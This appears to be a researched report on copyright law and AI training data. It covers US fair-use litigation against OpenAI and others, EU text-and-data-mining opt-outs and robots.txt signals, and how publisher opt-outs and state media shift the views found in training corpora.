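The largest of these cases is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The courts combined a dozen similar cases in April 2025. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Stein had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

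The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for the statutory minimum of $750, the damages would total $8.1 billion.

OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the figure is right, it is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gives readers a free copy of an article in ordinary use. It doesn't rebut the dilution argument, which doesn't depend on copied wording. In a brief filed the same day, the publishers also dispute that they gave implied permission, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

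The US government has sided with OpenAI on training in a statement of interest, which a legal blog summarises in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The government calls the market dilution theory "deeply flawed". It argues that judges should assess a model's outputs separately from its training, and that a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright law recognises unless it is substantially similar to the old one. The copyright scholar Sag (2026) mostly agrees with the statement in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. However, the statement does not bind Judge Stein, and Ross lost in the Third Circuit after drawing the court's attention to it, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* records.

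The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. Rijo reports that it considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but not the chatbot's fetching of web pages to reproduce in its answers. Stein could split the case this way, and the publishers could then win money without getting any articles removed from a pretraining corpus.

Whatever Stein decides, the losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, which doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit's rulings. Meanwhile, owners keep filing AI copyright lawsuits, including eight in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

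### Does it help to want better values?

No court in these cases has ruled on a developer's defence that it copied works to improve a model's values. Whether that defence would succeed must be inferred from how judges have treated other purposes.

Suppose a developer copies 5,000 recent memoirs by people who cared for a dying parent, because its assistant talks about old age only as a medical and financial problem. Under Alsup's reasoning, the training is already transformative, so the developer's good intention adds little to its case. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the judge would ask what the finished product does. A general assistant does not serve the purpose of a memoir, so the developer would still have a reasonable argument for fair use. Its argument would be weaker if it had copied advice columns for carers to sell an advice service for carers, because that service would compete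 with the columns, even if the developer was just as sincere about improving the model's values.

Value-shaping might make a fair use defence harder. A developer is free to teach a model that duty to parents comes before career. But a developer that says it needs particular memoirs for their tone and the way they describe grief comes close to admitting that it wants their protected expression.

Whether the developer needs to copy protected works also matters. The Third Circuit's remark about ease would weaken the case for copying them to teach conduct values, because the developer could probably use synthetic documents instead. The case is stronger for social outlook, since some views may have no good substitute in text that is free to use. Even then, the developer would need evidence that the memoirs change what the finished assistant says.

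Public benefit can count in favor of fair use. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with a company that had published building standards online after governments wrote them into law. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* explains that the trial court had found that giving the public access to the law was a transformative purpose and that the evidence of market harm was equivocal. The transcript of the oral argument at the Third Circuit (2026) shows that Ross's lawyer asked the court to rule for Ross on the strength of that decision. Ross also argued that its service widened access to the law, but it lost. One difference is that the public needed the exact text of the standards, because that text was the law, whereas Ross could have served the public without the headnotes. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski has argued that fair use can help make AI less biased,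 but a developer would still have to explain why that benefit required copying these works.

A good purpose would not make a pirated library lawful under Judge Alsup's approach. It would also do little to defeat a market dilution claim, since an assistant that writes movingly about old age may take more sales from memoirs than one that writes badly.

### Bought, free or synthetic text

*Bartz* gives developers a strong reason to buy books. A used paperback costs a few dollars, while the settlement cost about $3,000 per pirated work. Under the ruling, an author who dislikes the developer or its politics cannot keep a book out of the corpus by refusing a licence, because the developer can buy a copy. If other courts follow Alsup, copyright law need not exclude many viewpoints published in print. Buying and scanning works less well for news sites and forums, which have no paper copy and often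 attach terms to access.

*Ross* gives developers a reason to use free text, at least where it would serve the same purpose as protected works. The Third Circuit weighed the availability of ten million free opinions against Ross on two fair use factors, the purpose of the use and the amount copied. A judge might one day ask a language-model developer why it did not use public domain books or synthetic documents instead. No court has yet required developers to use such alternatives, and the answer would probably depend on whether they produce as good a model.

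A ruling that training needs a licence would have a larger effect, because owners could then set a price or refuse. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told Stein such a rule would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". The department also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. Its economic argument is plausible, although the government wants OpenAI to win. Large developers would license the archives they valued most, while smaller ones would have to rely on public domain and synthetic text.

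## How does the European opt-out work, and must developers obey it?

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. A developer that meets the conditions of either may copy protected works without asking the owner or having to persuade a judge that the copying was fair. The wider exception applies only if the copyright owner has not opted out. A developer that ignores a valid opt-out therefore infringes copyright unless it has a licence or another exception applies.

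These rules apply to copying inside the EU. The AI Act may matter more for a company that trains its models elsewhere.

### Who may mine, and what

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works to mine them for scientific research. The owner can't opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable. A non-profit body can qualify, unless a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

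Article 4 allows anyone to mine text and data for any purpose, including profit, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The owner can reserve the right to mine, but must do so expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For content on the public internet, the directive gives a machine-readable reservation as an example.

Both articles require the miner to have lawful access to the work, such as through a subscription or a web page that anyone can open for free. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thinks this condition rules out using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and bypassing technical protection. On that reading, a European court would not need to choose between Judge Alsup's and Judge Chhabria's approaches to pirated books, because the exception would not cover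 the download.

A developer's rights under Article 4 do not depend on whether its purpose is good. If the copyright owner has opted out, the developer may not rely on Article 4 to use carers' memoirs, even to improve its assistant's values. The opt-out can also block the buy-and-scan method that *Bartz* allowed in the United States, because a European publisher can print a reservation on the copyright page. The reservation probably need not be machine-readable, since the directive accepts other forms, including a plain declaration, for works that are not online.

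### Is training a kind of mining?

The directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and lawyers dispute whether its exceptions cover generative AI. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out the definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Pretraining fits this definition fairly well, since it adjusts a model's weights to match patterns in text. The difficulty is that the trained model then writes new text, which may compete with the works it learned from.

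Szpunar's opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, concerns the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, the answer included a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention. The company sued under a related right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not for infringement of copyright in the articles.

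A court in Budapest put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer those two because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his remarks on it were provisional.

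Szpunar took the matter in two main steps, first asking whether training involves copying at all. Bonadio's Google-funded paper *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) argues that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not store protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may well be reproduction. Szpunar concluded that using works for training does involve reproducing them, and he considered the stages up to and including training separately from the finished model.

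The second step was whether the mining exception excuses the copying. It generally does, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar also checked this result against the three-step test in international copyright law, under which every exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. He found no reason in the test to read the exception more narrowly. The market dilution argument from *Kadrey* would most naturally enter EU law through the last two parts of the test, so his view makes that argument harder to use against training in Europe.

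Szpunar's opinion largely favoured Google on training, but it also said that chatbot answers can infringe if they reuse so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated the opinion as bad news for Google, which is fair for the part about chatbot answers.

The opinion does not bind the Court, although Cornelißen notes that the judges often follow such opinions. They began deliberating after Szpunar delivered it, with no date set for judgment. The case was still pending on 16 November 2026, when Schrepel (2026) criticised the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. The judges could decline to address training. The European Copyright Society, an association of copyright scholars, had already called the facts in the Hungarian court's reference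 unclear and urged caution.

Schrepel criticizes the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central assumption. Bargaining power matters for the opt-out because a right to refuse does little for a publisher that can't afford to use it.

### What counts as a valid opt-out?

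The law firm Hannes Snellman lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to opt out. Terms and conditions are less clearly machine-readable, because companies write them in ordinary sentences for people to read. Two Hamburg courts have considered whether they suffice.

LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators. It downloaded the images to check that the captions matched. One was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, on the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued, and in September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which has no opt-out. The court added, although its decision didn't depend on this, that a reservation in plain language might well be machine-readable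 now that software can understand it.

The appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025. It thought the general exception also protected LAION, because the agency's terms were not a valid opt-out. Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION made its copy, could interpret those terms.

If other courts adopt this approach, the same sentence on a website could fail to bind a crawler in 2021 but bind one in 2026. Szpunar takes a similar view. Cornelißen reports that he accepts robots.txt and Google's own opt-out control as valid, and thinks website terms could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. A developer that sells a model capable of summarising contracts would have trouble arguing that its crawler can't understand a sentence prohibiting AI training.

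The LAION rulings also leave a narrow way around the opt-out. A research body can collect material despite the owner's refusal and publish a dataset that commercial developers then use. But LAION's dataset contained links to images, so a company that downloads those images makes new copies, which need their own legal justification.

### How the signals work

Most website opt-outs are in robots.txt. If the newspaper that published the column about the health minister wanted to refuse training but allow it for its press releases, the file might read:

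```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
```

Each group starts with a name and then lists paths on the site. The first group disallows every path for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The second names Google-Extended, a label that Google checks before it uses pages for Gemini. The third is new and names a use instead of a company's crawler or product. The longer path takes precedence, so this group leaves the press releases available for training even though the line above excludes the whole site.

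The older kind of rule requires a publisher to name every crawler it wants to block. A rule written in 2023 to block GPTBot does not cover the crawler of a company founded in 2025. These rules can also block more than the publisher intends. A publisher that blocks Common Crawl to keep its articles away from AI companies also removes them from an archive that researchers use.

The new signal is meant to fix this. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it on 30 October 2026 as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. According to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026), Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI has promised to do so within months, and Anthropic has begun work but has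 not given a date. The draft is one engineer's proposal and is not yet a standard. The task force's working group is still drafting a broader vocabulary, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026).

Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a general rule addressed to all crawlers does not trigger the new signal, so no robots.txt file written before the draft contains a shared opt-out. Sasson adds that the signal only governs what a company does with a page after fetching it, so a publisher that wants to keep crawlers out must still block each one by name.

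The companies also interpret the shared opt-out differently. Microsoft treats training separately from grounding, in which a chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question. Google will treat the opt-out as a refusal of both, unless the site has a separate Google-Extended rule. Google-Extended also covers both uses with a single setting, so a newspaper that uses it to keep its archive out of the next Gemini model will also remove its pages from those the Gemini app consults, though not from ordinary Google search results. This illustrates Schrepel's bargaining problem, because the publishers most likely to opt out are those that can do without the readers Gemini sends them.

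Whoever controls a website controls its robots.txt file, so our columnist can't opt out if the newspaper wants to stay in. If another site reprints her column, the newspaper's file has no effect there. Nor can a novelist put a robots.txt file on a pirate library. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by the organisation behind the best-known free licences, proposes an EU register of opt-outs. A register that listed individual works could cover the column on any site, if someone found a way to recognise it.

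None of these signals removes copies that developers already hold. Common Crawl's archive goes back many years, and changing a file today affects only later visits. The directive has no specific rule for an opt-out made after a lawful copy. It lets the miner keep the copy for as long as mining requires, and a developer could argue that it will need the text for every future model. But a court might treat each new training run as a new use that the owner can refuse. Either way, the opt-out doesn't affect models already trained on the text, unless their weights also count as copies.

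### Do the weights contain copies?

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that storing song lyrics in a model's weights can count as reproduction under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though the model stored them as probabilities spread over many numbers, because people could still get them out. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not cover this, because memorising a text goes beyond analysing it. The ruling was open to appeal.

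A week earlier, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It argued instead that Stability AI was bringing an "infringing copy" into the country each time it made the weights available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had. She later allowed Getty to appeal.

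The two courts applied different laws to different facts. In the Munich case, the model reproduced nine texts nearly word for word, whereas the London court proceeded on the basis that the model contained no stored images. Both results fit the view that a model's weights contain a copy of a work if and only if the model has memorised it.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured in 2025 how often that happens with books. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave an open model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so. This is a demanding standard, because a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6% to have an even chance of getting 50 right in a row. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta,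 the share was 0.13%.

Whether a model contains copies of its training data depends on the text. Llama 3.1 70B seems to contain a large part of one famous book and almost nothing of an ordinary one, probably because passages from famous books are repeated across the web. So the weights may well not contain a copy of the column about the village hospitals, although the model learned a little from it. A court that treats memorised text as a copy can order the developer to stop offering a model that recites song lyrics, but it can't use that reasoning against an attitude the model picked up from thousands of columns it can't recite.

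### Training outside the EU

Memorised copies also matter because copyright is territorial. German copyright law normally governs only what someone does in Germany. If a company downloads a Hungarian newspaper and trains on it in Texas, US law governs those copies. But if the finished weights contain the text and the company puts them on a server in Frankfurt, there is a copy in Germany.

Szpunar first considers whether EU law can protect owners against training done outside the Union, and then, as a separate question, whether training involves copying. He concludes that, for chatbot answers, the press publishers' right can apply in a case like this one without breaching the territorial principle. A European publisher that can't sue over the training may therefore still be able to sue over what the chatbot shows its users.

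The AI Act instead regulates what companies may sell. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under the directive, using state-of-the-art technology. Developers of open models must comply too. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and it's debatable whether an obligation to have a policy can make copying that was lawful in the United States a breach in the EU.

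The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into specific commitments. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs. They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers away from sites that EU courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates, and to provide a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act also binds companies that did not sign.

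OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the new shared signal a "voluntary effort". That is accurate in the United States, as far as copyright law goes. In the EU, however, a court could well find that the signal is a clear machine-readable reservation, and a developer that copied the page for training there would then have to respect it or lose the exception.

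Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines go to the public purse, so a publisher that wants compensation must still sue for infringement. It must then show that the developer used its text, which is difficult even with the public summary of training content that the Act requires.

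The Commission was still consulting on copyright in autumn 2026. Creative Commons complained in its 19 October submission that there was no agreed opt-out standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post for a technology industry project, warned the Commission against requiring opt-out mechanisms that don't work well and asked it to support international standards instead. Both want a single standard, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of the confusion until one exists.

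### Japan and the United Kingdom

Other countries have different rules. Japan's Copyright Act has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, even for commercial purposes, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in the work. Owners have no general right to opt out, but the exception does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm their interests, for example where someone copies a database that its owner sells for analysis. The UK's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out like the EU's. Musicians and writers strongly opposed it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

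*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, compares such regimes and argues that easier access to text means less direct benefit for its owners, and that no rule maximises both. Biga considers the EU's opt-out a reasonable compromise if reservations become standardised and machine-readable, and notes that copyright still applies to a model's outputs even where training is free. Biga also warns that restrictive rules make it risky to digitise local archives, so countries that adopt them give up the chance of models that represent their own culture well. This argument favours Meta's interests, but it is strongest for small languages, where a handful of opt-outs could remove most of the recent text.

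## Whose views disappear from the data when publishers opt out?

Opt-outs change the mix of views in a corpus only if some kinds of publisher opt out more than others, and some do. By 2025 most reputable English-language news sites barred at least one AI crawler, while few sites that spread misinformation did. It is less clear how much of the reputable sites' text developers lose, and nobody has yet measured whether losing it changes a model's values.

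### Who blocks AI crawlers

Many publishers began blocking AI crawlers after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler GPTBot would obey robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an early audit of 14,000 websites by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of sites, according to Lawenda (2026) in *Who sets the consent signal?* Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of C4, one of these corpora, whereas websites' terms of service restricted 45%. If European courts accept ordinary website terms as valid opt-outs, the amount of text covered by opt-outs could be several times larger.

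In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They took both groups from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers rate outlets for political bias and accuracy. They fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven places around the world and looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Among all sites, the figures were about 58% and 7%.

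Archived copies of the files show that the share of reputable sites with such a ban rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The reputable group contained only outlets rated as centrist, slightly left, slightly right or pro-science, so this comparison can't separate accuracy from political moderation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at political leaning directly. Among 3,668 outlets rated by the same organisation, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

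A second measure doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. It comes from earlier researchers, who matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and worked out whether Democrats or Republicans shared more links to each site. Of the sites that both parties' voters shared fairly evenly, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites that mostly Democrats shared and 7.0% of sites that mostly Republicans shared. Politically central sites blocked the most on both measures, but left-leaning sites blocked noticeably more than right-leaning ones only on the reviewers' ratings. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler about equally often, at 2.6% and 3.0%.

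The views most likely to disappear are those of large mainstream newsrooms. These newsrooms have their own values, including views about which sources deserve trust and which positions are extreme. If a mainstream newspaper publishes a column about village hospitals and a partisan website publishes an angry reply, a crawler that obeys robots.txt is more likely to collect the reply.

Robots.txt is only a request, however, and some sites block crawlers outright. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked them. Under an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference between the two groups' robots.txt files probably overstates the difference in what a crawler can collect from them, at least for ClaudeBot.

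Outside news publishing, an opt-out may not reflect anyone's view of AI. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found opt-outs on between 0.70% and 3.82% of them, depending on the country. A platform or hosting company had set the opt-out by default in 78% of the Czech cases and 71% of the Slovak ones, but in only 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries. A single e-commerce platform accounts for much of the Czech and Slovak total. Losing the pages of online shops is unlikely to have much effect on the views a model expresses, so the number of opt-outs in a country is a poor guide to which views are missing from that country's data.

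### What the crawls contain

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined FineWeb, a public training dataset filtered from Common Crawl, because changes in robots.txt files don't directly show what developers received. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share they report for strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, but their discussion section gives much larger increases that don't match these figures. They don't claim that opt-outs caused either change.

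A larger change shows up in state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while others, such as Russia's RT, are state-controlled. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates editorial control. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. The share of English state media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

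That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole became a smaller part of the English web crawls over the same period. Multiplying the shares gives each group's part of all English pages:

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | 38.6% | 93.1% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of state media | 61.2% | 5.7% |
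| **Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages** | **0.14%** | **0.18%** |
| **Independent outlets, as a share of all pages** | **0.22%** | **0.011%** |

Controlled outlets gained only slightly, while independent ones lost about 95% of their share. (Some pages have no rating. If one counts all of those as independent, the last figure is 0.013%.)

Opt-outs can explain only part of this loss. Li and colleagues describe two sudden shifts. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024 pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. The researchers attribute this second shift to publishers opting out. But by the end of 2023 independent outlets already made up only about 0.06% of all pages, partly because the rest of the web had grown. The opt-outs could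 explain the further fall to 0.011%, a loss of roughly four-fifths in under two years.

The timing supports Li and colleagues' explanation. They date the second shift to late 2024, but their figures for individual crawls show the controlled share jumping earlier, from about 70% at the end of 2023 to 81% in early 2024. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking Common Crawl's crawler rose from 5% to 33% between September 2023 and January 2024. Still, Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts rather than from the broadcasters' robots.txt files.

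The ratings also need care, because Li and colleagues merged seven levels of control into two and applied the 2025 ratings to every year. State Media Monitor reclassified the parent company of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, from independent to controlled in 2025, so articles it published in 2013 also count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. On that basis, independent outlets would still have fallen steeply, from about 0.24% of all pages to at most 0.03%. The "controlled" label also does not measure accuracy, and it covers both Al Jazeera English and China's Xinhua news agency.

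State media makes up a tiny part of the English corpus but a larger share of the data in smaller languages. These figures exclude private newspapers and broadcasters. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual dataset and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets in both cases. It also supplies 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, all from independent public broadcasters. If the broadcasters behind the Gaelic pages opted out, about one in sixteen Gaelic pages would disappear, along with much of the professional journalism in the language.

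### Can state media in the corpus change a model's answers?

Less than 1% of a corpus can supply much of the text on a narrow subject, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public dataset based on Common Crawl.

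About 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched government text, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest apparently contained copied wording or shared a source with the government text, so a government's text can reach a corpus through thousands of sites that the government doesn't run.

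To test the effect, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on the scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked every version 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared the answers with those of the original model.

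After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on random web pages answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China's system as a form of democracy.

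This is better evidence on political outlook than the correlations between corpora and answers described earlier, because the researchers chose what each model was trained on. The effect also survived post-training, though that training was in English and didn't target the subject. But the experiment added one-sided text to the training data, whereas opt-outs remove other text. In the English crawls, the absolute share of controlled outlets barely changed. The experiment doesn't show whether a model moves towards a government's position when it is trained on the same amount of that government's media and much less independent reporting.

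Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 other countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language, commercial models tended to give more pro-government answers in that language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues report that these results also hold for the newest models available when they published. The cause could be state media in the training data, but ordinary people in a country may also write more favourably about its government, or avoid criticising it.

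Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Copyright law leaves the choice to the owner. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to refuse, but a government that wants foreigners to hear its side of a territorial dispute has a reason to make its articles freely available. For example, Russian outlets write that Crimea rejoined Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. In WorldStateMedia, English articles from Russian-controlled outlets outnumber those from Ukrainian ones by about 50 to one.

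### What a model loses if its developer obeys every opt-out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how obeying opt-outs affects model performance. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a scoring model rates as most educational. They trained one model on the full dataset and another on a version that excluded every site that barred at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had collected its pages years before the ban. These exclusions cut the dataset by 8%. They call the difference in performance between the two models the data compliance gap.

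On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored almost the same. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, to see what would happen if the whole industry opted out, the average was 42.6%.

The researchers did find that the model that respected opt-outs was worse at rejecting false claims written to mislead and at answering questions about facts from tables and lists. When they continued training a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, restoring the blocked medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a mixed test of public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much smaller training run, the same change made no consistent difference.

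These tests measure capability through questions about facts or plain reasoning, so two models could score the same but differ in outlook. Opinions may also be harder to replace than facts. If every newspaper opts out, a model can still learn from blogs and encyclopaedias that a hospital closed, but it may have no other source for one newspaper's judgement that the closure betrayed the people who relied on the hospital.

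Fan and colleagues' corpus provides only indirect evidence of what happens to opinions. After they removed the blocked sites, the mix of topics and formats stayed almost the same, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Much of the removed wording also survived elsewhere. Documents that shared a 50-word passage with a *New York Times* article fell only from 0.354% of the full dataset to 0.267% of the filtered one, largely because other sites had republished the articles. If sites republish popular articles more often, a newspaper's minority opinions would be the most likely to disappear.

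### From a blocked site to a changed value

An opt-out can change a model's values only if the developer loses the text, and old crawls often preserve it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. A developer that uses the old crawls still has the views mainstream newspapers published up to about 2023 but lacks those published since, so any effect should be strongest on new controversies and should grow as the old text ages.

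Licences restore some of the newer text, but only to the companies that pay. Newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and Germany's *Bild* let in OpenAI's crawlers but barred other companies' crawlers. The same robots.txt file can therefore keep a newspaper out of the training data for one company's next model and leave it in another's. Users can also bring text back. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a site blocks GPTBot but not the tool ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for its users, the site's text can end up in chats that a company may later train on.

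A crawler can also ignore the request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But in June 2024 the press reported that Perplexity's crawler disregarded it, and the next month 26 reputable news sites withdrew the partial access they had given that crawler. If opt-outs do skew a corpus, developers that ignore them get a fuller range of views than developers that respect them.

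Developers could undo part of the shift that opt-outs cause if they filtered out misinformation sites, but filters can't restore a missing newspaper. The share of FineWeb that meets FineWeb-Edu's standard for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so opt-outs have not visibly lowered quality in that sense. But FineWeb-Edu's filter doesn't measure factual accuracy or political balance, so a well-written partisan essay could score highly.

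Post-training might then remove any remaining difference, above all on well-known disputes. Waight and colleagues' model kept its slant, but its post-training didn't cover the subject. Comparing finished commercial models won't show how much of the difference deliberate training in neutrality removes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

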